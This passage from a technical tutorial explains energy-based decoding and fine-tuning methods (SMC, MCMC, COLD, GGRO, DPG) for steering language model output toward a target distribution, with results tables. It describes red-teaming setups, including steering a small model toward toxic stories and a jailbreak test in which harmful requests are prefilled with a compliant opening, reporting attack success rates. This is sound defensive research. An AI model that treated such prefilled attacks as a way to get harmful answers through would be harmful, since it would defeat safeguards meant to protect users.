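3. Give each particle a weight: the base model's probability for the new token divided by the proposal's, times the new lookahead estimate divided by the previous one. At the last token, use exp(−βE) itself as the new estimate.
4. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights multiply and those with low weights tend to disappear.
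5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the responses are complete. Then skip the final redraw and return one response with probability proportional to its last weight.

In the example with A and B, if we use 1,000 particles, exact lookahead terms and the base model as the proposal, about 900 particles begin with A and 100 with B. Each A particle has a tenth of the weight of a B particle, so the redraw leaves about 474 particles with A and 526 with B, which is the right balance. With ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none begins with B, and redrawing cannot add one.

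The output approaches the target distribution as the number of particles N grows, even if the lookahead estimates are poor. The estimates cancel when we multiply a particle's weights over all the steps, which leaves exp(−βE) times the correction for the proposal. With poor estimates, though, it may take a great many particles to get close.

A better proposal reduces the number of particles needed. Zhao and colleagues' network estimates the lookahead term for every token in the vocabulary at once, so the decoder can sample each token in proportion to its base probability times its estimate. If the estimates were exact, all the weights would be equal and one particle would be enough.

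Training raises the network's estimates on prefixes of samples from the target and lowers them on prefixes that the current estimates favor. Maximum likelihood training of an energy uses the same contrast, but here it is applied separately to every prefix length. Exact target samples are often unavailable, so the method can approximate them by weighting complete responses with their true energies.

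Their experiments steer toward unwanted text, which is useful for finding a model's failures before users do. In the hardest test, a language model with 33 million parameters had to write children's stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Filtering the base model's output could take hundreds of thousands of draws per story. SMC with the base model as the proposal came close to the target distribution when given enough particles. The learned proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer, and the redraws made no visible difference when it was used.

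Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely single samples from the learned proposals matched the target. The table gives the KL divergence of the target from the output in nats, where lower is better. The toxicity target here is softer than the 99% threshold. The last two rows are methods that fine-tune the language model instead.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap in a text |
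| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, as above | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Matching each estimate to the next step's | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

The contrastive method did best on toxicity and reviews, and DPG did best at gap filling, where exact target samples were available for training. FUDGE did worst on two of the three tasks. Gap filling was much harder because each test example needed a different ending, and one network had to learn the lookahead terms for all of them. The models were tiny by current standards and the responses were short, so these results support the method but don't show that it scales to long answers from a large chatbot.

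### Exact lookahead for formal constraints

For some constraints, a computer can calculate part of the lookahead exactly. Dang and colleagues consider rules that a finite automaton can check. An automaton reads a text one token at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the text if it ends in an approved state. Bans on particular phrases and many formatting rules can be checked this way.

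Before generation starts, the decoder works backward from the final position and records, for each state and number of remaining tokens, whether an approved state can still be reached. During generation, it masks every token that leads to a state from which the text can't finish in time. This guarantees compliance within the maximum length and slows generation only slightly more than ordinary masking does (10% versus 8%). But it leaves A at 90% in the example, because A has some compliant continuations.

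To correct the probabilities as well, Dang and colleagues approximate the base model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model whose next state depends only on its current one. Multiplying this model by the automaton gives another hidden Markov model, so the decoder can efficiently add up the probabilities of all compliant completions. The sum is exact for the simpler model but approximate for the base model, and SMC can correct the difference.

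In a function-calling test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write valid JSON calls to software tools. Ordinary masking with SMC satisfied the format 95.3% of the time with 4 particles and 95.4% with 16, while both new methods always satisfied it. The table gives the percentage of calls that were also correct.

| Method | 2 particles | 16 particles | Time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary masking | 68.2 | 69.7 | 1.1× |
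| With a small hidden Markov model | 68.6 | 71.5 | 3.1× |
| With a large hidden Markov model | 69.2 | 71.6 | 10.2× |

The large model reached 70.5% with four particles, more than ordinary masking did with 16, but it takes longer to generate each token, which offsets much of the benefit of using fewer particles. On a database query-writing test, the small model did worse than ordinary masking with one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) but better with four (67.9% against 65.4%). An approximate lookahead can make results worse when the decoder has no other particles to correct it.

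These guarantees don't extend to most safety rules. An automaton that bans a dangerous phrase misses paraphrases of it, and also blocks warnings that contain the phrase unless someone writes an exception.

### Signs of trouble

SMC can return N responses that are almost identical. Each redraw eliminates some particles, so after enough steps all the survivors descend from one ancestor and share its opening. This happens even when the weights are equal, and unequal weights make it happen faster. Population geneticists study the same process, and their standard result for equal weights is that the common ancestor is about 2N steps back on average. With 16 particles and a redraw at every token, that is roughly 30 tokens, so 16 responses of 500 tokens would typically differ only in the last few dozen.

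The effective sample size doesn't reveal this collapse, because it depends only on the current weights, which are equal again after each redraw. A developer can detect it by recording each particle's ancestor and counting how many distinct ones remain from, say, 50 tokens earlier. Redrawing only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as N/2, slows the collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' toxicity test, this gave similar results to redrawing at every step. Running several smaller groups of particles independently also preserves some variety, though each group is more likely to miss a rare compliant opening.

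Late dead ends are more serious for safety. If every particle already contains "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with", adding particles at that point only produces more versions of the same mistake. Under a hard constraint, all the weights can fall to zero and the run fails, but a soft constraint gives equally unsafe responses equal weights, so the run appears to succeed and returns one of them.

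The average weight at each step shows where the problem arose. It should stay close to 1 after the first step if the base model is the proposal and the lookahead estimates are accurate. If it drops sharply at the last token, when the true energy replaces the estimate, the estimates were too favorable for the surviving particles. A drop in the middle means the particles reached a point where few good continuations remained.

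Multiplying the average weights from all the steps also gives an unbiased estimate of Z(x). The logarithm of this estimate, averaged over many runs, is never above log Z(x) but can be far below it, for instance if most runs miss the compliant responses. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound by running SMC with one exact target sample that every redraw has to keep. If the two bounds nearly agree, the decoder's output is close to the target distribution. Finding that sample can take hundreds of thousands of draws, so the check suits a test set better than live use. A deployed decoder has to rely on the weights. If they collapse, it can restart from an earlier point or return a fixed refusal.

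## Revising a draft with MCMC and gradients

A decoder that writes from left to right can't fix an early mistake. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a complete draft and repeatedly revises it, using a rule that eventually produces drafts that follow the target distribution.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Let y be the current draft and g(y′ | y) the probability that the sampler proposes changing it to y′. The Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts the change with probability

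min(1, [q(y′ | x) × g(y | y′)] / [q(y | x) × g(y′ | y)])

and otherwise keeps y for another step. The target distribution q appears above and below the line, so Z(x) cancels, as Dai and Du point out. The sampler needs only the two energies, the base model's probabilities and the proposal's probabilities.

If the chain already follows the target distribution, the rule makes it move from y to y′ exactly as often as from y′ to y for every pair of drafts, so the distribution doesn't change. If repeated proposals can also reach every response, and the chain doesn't fall into a fixed cycle, it converges to the target distribution from any first draft.

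When the base model rewrites the ending of the draft, as in Energy-Based Decoding, its own probabilities cancel too, which leaves

min(1, exp(−β(E(x, y′) − E(x, y))))

At β = 1, the chain always accepts a move from energy 3 to energy 1. It accepts the reverse move with probability exp(−2), or about 13.5%. If these were the only two endings, and the base model wrote each half the time, the chain would spend 1/1.135 ≈ 88% of its steps on the lower-energy ending, which matches that ending's probability under the target distribution.

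The chain can take many steps to converge, though. Suppose each proposal rewrites the whole answer, for the prompt on which 99% of the base model's answers are unsafe, with a penalty of 5 nats. The chain then moves from an unsafe answer to a safe one 1% of the time, and from a safe answer to an unsafe one 0.67% of the time. At these rates, the share of unsafe answers eventually settles at the target's 40%, but it is still 88% after 12 steps and 51% after 100. Importance resampling with 100 draws gives 57%, so MCMC does only slightly better when acceptable text is this rare. Keeping a good opening and rewriting only the ending can do much better. If the first line already commits the response to a dangerous recipe, however, this helps only if the rewrite includes that line.

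### Changing one word at a time

*Mix and Match* makes much smaller changes. It uses BERT, a masked language model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, as part of the energy and as the source of proposals. The energy adds BERT's fluency score to a classifier's score for the wanted property. For editing an existing sentence, it also includes penalties for the number of changed words and for drift in meaning. One step goes as follows:

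1. Mask a randomly chosen word.
2. Let BERT propose a replacement.
3. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(E(old) − E(new)) × b(old word) / b(new word)), where b is BERT's probability for the word given the rest of the sentence.

The last factor stops the chain from favoring a word merely because BERT proposes it often. The sampler passes over the text 8 to 15 times and keeps the number of tokens fixed.

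Single-word changes make it hard to get from one good sentence to another. To turn "New York" into "Los Angeles", the chain has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If each raises the energy by 10 nats, the chain takes that step about once in 22,000 attempts. In *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) saw something similar when they tested methods on rewriting a story's ending to fit a changed premise with few edits. *Mix and Match* scored higher than their method on keeping edits small (85 against 57) but lower on coherence with the new premise (65 against 73). They think it got stuck near the original ending. It also took 33.5 seconds per sample with the larger BERT model.

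### Sampling from powers of the base model

MCMC is useful even without a separate scorer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to improve reasoning by sampling from the fourth power of the base model's distribution, which is the target for the energy −log p0(y | x) at β = 3. Their theory is that solutions are more often correct when the model assigns a high probability to the whole solution.

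The sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it tries to revise the text ten times. Each time, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block using low-temperature sampling, and uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject the rewrite.

In an earlier example, a response can begin with A, which has one completion of probability 0.4, or with B, which has three of probability 0.2 each. At β = 1, low-temperature sampling gives each of B's completions three times too much weight relative to A's, so responses begin with A 31% of the time instead of 57%. When each proposal rewrites the whole response, the acceptance rule restores the 57% by accepting only a third of the proposed moves from A to B and all of those from B to A.

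The table gives Karan and Du's results in percent. GRPO is the fine-tuning algorithm mentioned earlier, here trained on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
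| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Much of the gain over ordinary sampling comes from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. MCMC adds another 4 to 15 points in these rows but generates about nine times as many tokens. The comparison with GRPO in the last row is weak, because GRPO left that model worse at programming than it was before training.

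A later test was less favorable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token. On 90 older problems, it stayed at 10.0%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often assign high probability to repetitive text, so the problem may be the energy rather than the sampler.

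Other work tries to reduce the computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the revisions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with sequential Monte Carlo. None of these methods adds a safety constraint. If the base model's most likely answer to a prompt is unsafe, raising the model's distribution to a power greater than 1 makes that answer more common.

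### COLD: gradients on soft tokens

Most random word changes make a text worse, so MCMC rejects most of its proposals. When the energy is a neural network, its gradient can be used to estimate at once how every possible replacement would change the energy. But a gradient describes small continuous changes, and words are discrete, so these estimates can be inaccurate.

COLD, the method Qin and colleagues introduced, gets around this with soft tokens. Each position holds one adjustable score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into proportions, say 70% "vinegar" and 30% "lemon". The language model reads the corresponding weighted average of the words' embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent them. The energy is then a smooth function of the scores, written ỹ, and the sampler can apply Langevin dynamics:

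ỹ ← ỹ − η × (gradient of E at ỹ) + random noise

The gradient term moves the draft toward lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling in the nearest low point. The energy is a weighted sum of terms, with weights set by hand:

- *Fluency.* At each position, the base model predicts the next token from the soft tokens before it. The term is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the soft token, and is lowest when the two match. A second model that reads from right to left can add a similar term.
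- *Fit with later text.* If the draft has to lead into a fixed sentence, this term is the negative log-probability of that sentence after the draft.
- *Wording.* A differentiable count of matching word sequences rewards required keywords or closeness to a reference text.

A safety classifier could supply another energy term, as long as it is differentiable and accepts soft tokens as input. In practice, it should use the same vocabulary as the base model, or the developer needs a way to translate between the two.

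The full procedure has four steps:

1. Let the base model write a draft by taking its most likely token each time, and use its scores as the starting soft tokens.
2. Make 2,000 Langevin updates with step size η = 0.1, reducing the noise level from 1 to 0.01 along the way.
3. Convert the result to words from left to right. At each position, the base model lists its k most likely next tokens, and the decoder takes the one with the highest soft score. For keyword tasks, the list also includes the required words.
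4. If the task needs only one output, repeat the process and choose among the results.

Qin and colleagues tested COLD on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. When the text had to include given keywords, COLD included 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method built for such tasks. COLD's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 to NeuroLogic's 29 and a human rating of 2.07 out of 3 to NeuroLogic's 2.53. In a second task, which was to write a sentence connecting the beginning and end of a story, judges rated the coherence of the whole story at 2.96 out of 5 for COLD, 2.87 for an earlier gradient method, and 2.70 for ordinary generation that ignored the ending. Removing any one of three constraint terms improved grammar but reduced coherence, so the terms conflicted with each other.

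Generating a sample about a sentence long took 33.6 seconds. With a 355-million-parameter model, it took 22.7 seconds, about 30% less than *Mix and Match* took with a BERT of similar size.

### MuCoLa, Voronoi sampling and BOLT

Later methods changed what the gradient steps update. MuCoLa (2022) updates word embeddings instead of vocabulary scores. After each Langevin step, it replaces the embedding at every position with the nearest word's embedding, so the draft is always made of real words.

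*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) divides the embedding space into cells, one per word, each containing the points closer to that word's embedding than to any other. It samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the draft as a particle moving over the energy landscape. The particle's momentum lets it travel further in one step than it could under Langevin dynamics, where it moves more like a random walk.

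BOLT (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) returns to left-to-right generation. It adds an adjustable bias to the base model's token scores at each position, generates a response, and uses the energy's gradient to adjust the biases before generating again. Each token depends on the actual tokens before it, which helps fluency. BOLT was also designed to need fewer updates than its predecessors. PPLM, an older method, instead takes its gradient steps on the model's hidden activations.

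*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* compares several of these methods on one task, getting a version of GPT-2 trained on restaurant descriptions to write about a particular type of food. For each method, the table covers 140 sentences of 20 tokens, and a separate classifier measured success. The last two rows are the paper's own samplers.

| Method | Success | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
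| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.1 | 0.56 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| MuCoLa | 50–60% | 33.1 | 0.40 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 0.37 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| p-NCG, then Gibbs with Langevin | 99% | 5.2 | 0.44 |

The last method almost always followed the instruction and was about as fluent as GPT-2 alone, but its outputs were somewhat less varied. The test is small, and short descriptions of restaurants are an easy case.

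### Do these samplers reach their target?

The same paper shows that COLD, MuCoLa and Structured Voronoi Sampling do not converge to their stated targets on real language models, however long they run.

COLD runs Langevin dynamics in the continuous space between words, so the time it spends near a word depends partly on the width of the energy valley around that word. The target distribution over real text doesn't depend on this width. Suppose two words have the same energy, so each should appear half the time. If the valley around the first is four times as wide as the valley around the second, Langevin dynamics spends about 80% of its time near the first. COLD's fluency term adds another mismatch. It is lowest when a soft token matches the base model's whole next-token distribution and grows without limit as the soft token approaches a single word, so it isn't the negative log-probability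 of any finished text. The top-k conversion to words changes the distribution again.

MuCoLa visits only real words, but its updates depend only on the slope of the energy at those words. If we raised the energy of one word by 5 nats and left every slope unchanged, the target distribution would make that word 148 times less likely, but MuCoLa would behave exactly as before. In the paper's toy language with two words, where everything can be calculated exactly, some step sizes brought MuCoLa fairly close to the target, but none made it exact, and COLD was far off.

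Structured Voronoi Sampling needs the volume of every word's cell, weighted by a bell curve. Calculating these volumes is infeasible in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the method assumes they are all equal. Amini and colleagues report that their samples were closer to a known reference distribution than those of other methods. The method also did best in the two-word toy language, but symmetry makes the volumes equal there, and real vocabularies lack that symmetry.

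A Metropolis-Hastings acceptance step would normally correct such errors, but for MuCoLa it requires the same infeasible volumes. The paper's sampler, p-NCG, avoids them by giving each candidate word a score directly:

exp(−½ × (estimated change in energy) − (distance from the current word) / 2α)

The gradient supplies the estimated change. The distance penalty, which can use various metrics, keeps the proposal near the current word, where the estimate is more reliable. Rescaling these scores gives each word a probability that the acceptance rule can use. The sampler can propose changes at all positions in parallel, which works well early on. Once a sentence has taken shape, the sampler changes at most one word at a time, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. The second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, then takes over, revising one position at a time and always proposing a different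 word.

A developer could skip the acceptance step and use a very small step size α, but sampling might then take too long to converge. For energies that are quadratic functions of the embeddings, the paper proves that the bias of p-NCG vanishes as α shrinks, but that the time to converge grows at least as fast as exp(c/α) for some constant c. Halving α squares that factor, for example from a thousand to a million.

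A sampler can be faithful to its target distribution and still produce poor text, because it will reproduce every fault in the energy. An incorrect sampler might also produce good text by accident, as the paper acknowledges. In the paper's experiments, the corrected samplers did better on success and fluency.

### Checking a chain

The easiest check is to turn the constraint off by setting β = 0. The target is then the base model, which gives exact samples with little compute, and the sampler's outputs should have the same distribution of log-probabilities as ordinary samples of the same length. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* reports a version of this test on GPT-2, with 2,000 ordinary samples as the reference. The energies from both corrected samplers soon settled at the reference average, while MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then leveled off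 at the wrong value.

A flat energy curve doesn't prove that a chain has converged, because the energy can also stay steady, even at the correct value, when the chain only moves between paraphrases of one answer. A better test is to start several chains from very different drafts, such as a refusal, a careful answer and an unsafe one. If the final texts still show where each chain began, the chains need more steps or larger changes. For safety, the most informative number is the share of chains that start unsafe and end safe.

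The acceptance rate helps explain a failure. A very low rate means the proposals change too much or the draft is in a deep local minimum. A rate near 100% can mean the proposals barely change anything, so it also helps to record how many words have changed since the start. For soft-token methods, the developer should also recompute the energy after conversion to words. If the energy rises sharply, the sampler has found a low-energy mixture of words that no actual sentence matches.

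### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Applying gradients at every position has worked poorly with modern chat models. SEA, a 2025 method, runs Langevin dynamics on the token scores of a full response and then uses the base model to clean up the result. Lin and Zhang (2026) tested SEA in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* and found that it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer but less helpful, and that its output was often incoherent.

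Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, uses the gradient of a reward model only where the base model's next token is uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

1. Let the base model write, always taking its most likely token, until the entropy exceeds a threshold. This gives a first candidate for the segment.
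2. Score the candidate with the reward model, and use the gradient to pick a different first token that should raise the reward. Lin and Zhang call this a nudging token.
3. Let the base model continue from the nudging token to the next uncertain position, which gives another candidate.
4. Repeat until there are eight candidates, keep the one with the highest reward, and start the next segment.

The main safety test gave the model harmful requests and started its answer with a compliant opening ("Sure, I can help with that."). A separate classifier judged whether the response was unsafe, and an AI judge scored helpfulness. False refusals are refusals of harmless requests.

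| Method | Successful attacks | False refusals | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 |
| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 7.34 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 |

The gradient seems to matter, since 38% of attacks succeeded when Lin and Zhang replaced the nudging tokens with ordinary samples from the base model. GGRO was also faster than best-of-64 on long reasoning answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 questions instead of 1,293, but slower on short conversational ones (252 minutes against 201). A quarter of the attacks still succeeded against GGRO, and it refused more harmless requests than best-of-64, including one for Minnie Mouse's home address. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, it reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%, about the same as the best competing method.

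The threshold is a weak point for safety. At 1.5, the setting in the table, about 10% of tokens were nudging tokens. At 2.0, the share fell to 6% and 38% of attacks succeeded. A model that is confident about a harmful continuation may never trigger an intervention. GGRO also searches for high reward without an acceptance step or a target distribution, so a developer can't use it to set the trade-off between energy and KL divergence.

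### Constraints inside diffusion language models

Diffusion language models revise a draft at each denoising step by predicting all the masked tokens, keeping some of the predictions and masking the rest again. Because the model predicts each token independently, checking each position separately isn't enough to enforce a rule. For example, if the output has to be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but choosing each character independently can produce "..".

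In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) solve this for rules that a finite automaton can check. As in Dang and colleagues' left-to-right method, a backward pass adds up the probabilities of all valid endings from each state of the automaton. Here, those probabilities come from the model's independent predictions. The sampler uses these sums to draw a complete valid text with exactly the right relative probability at every denoising step, so the final text always obeys the rule. Repeatedly splitting the text in half and working on the halves in parallel reduced the extra running time from 114% to 4%.

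Each draw is exact for that step's predictions but not for the model's output as a whole. The difference appears in the earlier example, where the base model begins with A 90% of the time and only 10% of its continuations from A comply. Suppose the second token is x or y, the rule forbids only "Ax", and the model always writes y after B.

| Response | Base model's probability | Correct under the rule | Independent predictions under the rule |
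| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ax | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Ay | 0.09 | 47% | 63% |
| By | 0.10 | 53% | 7% |
| Bx | 0 | 0% | 30% |

If the decoder keeps both tokens at once, 30% of its outputs are "Bx", which obeys the rule but which the base model never generates. If it keeps only the first token and predicts again, it avoids "Bx", but 63% of its outputs still begin with A. That is closer to the correct 47% than left-to-right masking, which gives 90%.

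The method helps most when the model can produce the correct answer but gets the format wrong. The table gives the percent accuracy for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model.

| Task | Most likely tokens, no rule | With rule | Random sampling, no rule | With rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to software tools (JSON) | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 36.4 | 92.4 | 4.7 | 91.9 |
| Database queries | 52.7 | 53.0 | 15.5 | 52.1 |
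| Mathematics word problems | 39.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

The Sudoku rule fixed only the layout and the given cells, and the model had to fill in the rest. On database queries and word problems, the rule greatly improved the results of random sampling but barely helped when the model took its most likely tokens, because most of the remaining errors were in the content. Dang and Ermon didn't test a safety rule. A learned safety energy has no small set of states to sum over, so it would need one of the approximate methods.

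## Fine-tuning the model toward the target distribution

All of these decoders use extra computation on every request. The alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the base model until its ordinary samples follow the target distribution. Dai and Du describe this as doing the work of inference during training instead of for every input. The fine-tuned model needs no more computation to generate text than the base model.

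### Two directions of KL divergence

Training can try to minimize either KL(π ‖ q) or KL(q ‖ π), where π(y | x) is the distribution of the model being trained and q(y | x) is the target. Both are zero when the model matches the target, but when it can't, minimizing one leads to a different approximation than minimizing the other.

Suppose the target distribution assigns 60% probability to the answer "New York" and 40% to "Los Angeles", and a simple model must choose each word independently.

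| Response | Target | Model with the smallest KL(π ‖ q) | Model with the smallest KL(q ‖ π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 60% | 100% | 36% |
| Los Angeles | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| New Angeles or Los York | 0% | 0% | 48% |

A language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so it can match some simple targets exactly, but an exact match is usually out of reach for long responses and rules about the whole text. The result then depends on which divergence fine-tuning minimizes between the model π and the target q. KL(π ‖ q), called mode-seeking, is infinite if the model ever produces a response that the target forbids, so the model may have to give up some responses that the target allows. KL(q ‖ π), called mass-covering, is infinite if the model never produces something that the target includes. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this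 forces the model to spread its probability widely, including over text that the target never produces.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is mode-seeking, because its loss exceeds the best possible value by a multiple of KL(π ‖ q). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this can make a model repeat itself when the reward is pass or fail. Repeating one passing response is much easier to learn than spreading probability over all passing responses in the right proportions, because the model only has to favor a single token at each position. Suppose a failing response has an energy of 1 and a passing response has an energy of 0. One model always gives the same passing response, at a KL divergence of 40 nats from the base model. Another gives varied responses at a divergence of 5 nats but fails 10% of the time. Their losses are 40 and 5 + 0.1β, so training favors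 the repetitive model once the strength β exceeds 350.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri et al., 2026) found that GRPO concentrates a model's probability on a single mode. Rewarding entropy or raising the sampling temperature spreads the outputs out again, but only toward a uniform distribution over tokens, which may not be the distribution the developer wants.

For a safety rule, losing variety is usually less serious than letting forbidden text through, which is a point in favor of the mode-seeking direction, KL(π ‖ q). But both divergences are averages, so rare failures contribute little to them. If a model matches the target except that 2% of its answers are forbidden, KL(q ‖ π) is only 0.02 nats. If the target penalizes unsafe answers by 5 nats instead of banning them, and 2% of the base model's answers are unsafe, KL(π ‖ q) is only 0.08 nats at the start of training.

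### Distributional policy gradients

To minimize KL(q ‖ π), a developer raises the average log-probability that the model gives to samples from the target. With enough such samples, this is ordinary supervised training. A developer can run a slow decoder in advance, collect its outputs and fine-tune on them, which is a form of distillation. But sampling from the target often takes too much compute even when done in advance. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore only approximates the mass-covering objective, within groups of sampled responses.

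Distributional policy gradients (DPG), the method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced, use weighted samples instead:

1. Draw a response y from a proposal g, which at first is the base model.
2. Compute the ratio r(y) = p0(y | x) × exp(−βE(x, y)) / g(y | x), as in quasi-rejection sampling.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to raise log π(y | x), with a step proportional to r(y).
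4. From time to time, replace the proposal with the trained model if the trained model is better.

Most reinforcement learning for language models is based on ordinary policy gradients, which sample from the current model and use the reward in place of the ratio r(y). In DPG, r(y) falls as the proposal becomes more likely to produce y. Once the proposal and the model both match the target, r(y) equals Z(x) for every response, and the updates average to zero.

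Step 4 changes the proposal only occasionally because a version that always sampled from the current model had trouble converging. The first tests used strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern. A small network trained on 500 examples rarely produced the pattern. Learning an energy from the same examples and then applying DPG made the pattern about 280 times as common. With 20,000 examples, the network had already learned the pattern, and the gain disappeared.

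DPG needs a correction when there are many prompts, because the average update for each prompt is proportional to Z(x). Under a hard constraint, if the base model complies 1% of the time on one prompt and 98% of the time on another, the first prompt's average update is 98 times weaker. Dividing by an estimate of Z(x) fixes this, but the estimate is least reliable where compliance is rare.

### The distributional control experiments

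Khalifa and colleagues improved DPG by estimating KL(q ‖ π) from the same samples and replacing the proposal whenever the trained model was closer to the target. They tested it on GPT-2 with 17 rules for individual texts. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required a classifier to put the text in a given class, such as "very positive". The required words appeared in 0.006% to 0.7% of GPT-2's normal output.

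Plain reinforcement learning soon reached the highest compliance, but its text was repetitive and far from GPT-2's. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty complied slightly more often than DPG, but it was less stable and its output was less varied. On the "very positive" rule, two sentences made up 80% of its 10,000 samples. DPG came closest to the target distribution and had the most varied output overall. Its compliance was still rising after 30,000 training steps but had not reached 100%.

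The biography experiments fell short in a similar way. When the only rule was that half the biographies should be about women, training raised their share from 7.4% to about 36%. The table shows four harder tests, in which every biography also had to be about someone in a given field.

| Required field | In that field before training | In that field after training | Women after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
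| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The rarer the field was before training, the further compliance fell short of 100% afterward. Khalifa and colleagues point out that full compliance is trivial if variety doesn't matter, since a model can repeat one acceptable sentence. But a safety rule that a model breaks 7% to 25% of the time would need another safeguard.

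GPT-2 is out of date, but the approach has newer versions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) applies it to reasoning, where the target is the base model conditioned on passing an automatic check. It uses α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL divergence as limits, so a developer can choose how much precision to trade for diversity. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses no scorer. It trains a model so that the statistics of its generated text match those of real completions, and reports the same accuracy as reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For a safety rule, this method has the same drawback as training an energy on human-written positives, because the model also copies the style of the examples.

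### Can the model represent the target?

A fine-tuned model still writes one token at a time, while an energy judges the whole response. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that this is no obstacle in principle. If responses have a maximum length, every energy-based distribution corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. For the target distribution here, the model's score for each token has to be

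log p0(yt | x, y<t) + log L(y≤t)

where L is the lookahead term. Exponentiating these scores and rescaling them gives the exact next-token rule. The fine-tuned model therefore has to learn the lookahead term for every prefix and store it in its weights.

Converting an autoregressive model into an energy takes time proportional to the length of the response, but explicitly converting an energy into an autoregressive model takes exponential time. Training avoids that calculation but introduces some error. Blondel and colleagues show that if no token's score is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the model and the target is at most 2Tε in either direction, where T is the maximum number of tokens. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, this bound is 10 nats. A standard property of the softmax gives a much tighter bound for small errors, Tε²/2, which is 0.025 nats in this case.

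ε is hard to keep small because it is the largest error over all prefixes. If one in 1,000 completions of some prefix complies but the model's score implies one in 100, the score is off by log 10 ≈ 2.3. Blondel and colleagues show that some transformer can make ε as small as desired. That transformer may be too large to build or too hard to train, so their result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that no compact model can follow certain rules.

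In tests on artificial languages small enough to compute Z exactly, an energy network that read in both directions and a left-to-right model reached the same loss, with nearly identical learning curves. Both learned from samples from the target distribution, which is easier than learning from an energy alone. In Deng and colleagues' larger experiments on real text, however, networks that read in both directions had an advantage.

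Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, use the same correspondence to study models during and after tuning. For pass/fail rewards, they show that KL(π ‖ q) depends only on the current and target pass rates if training follows an idealized path, which shifts probability from failing to passing answers without changing the proportions within either group. For the prompt with 1% safe answers and a target of 60%, the divergence starts at 0.86 nats. Real training can change those proportions a great deal, as when Khalifa and colleagues' comparison model converged on two sentences. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its target distribution.

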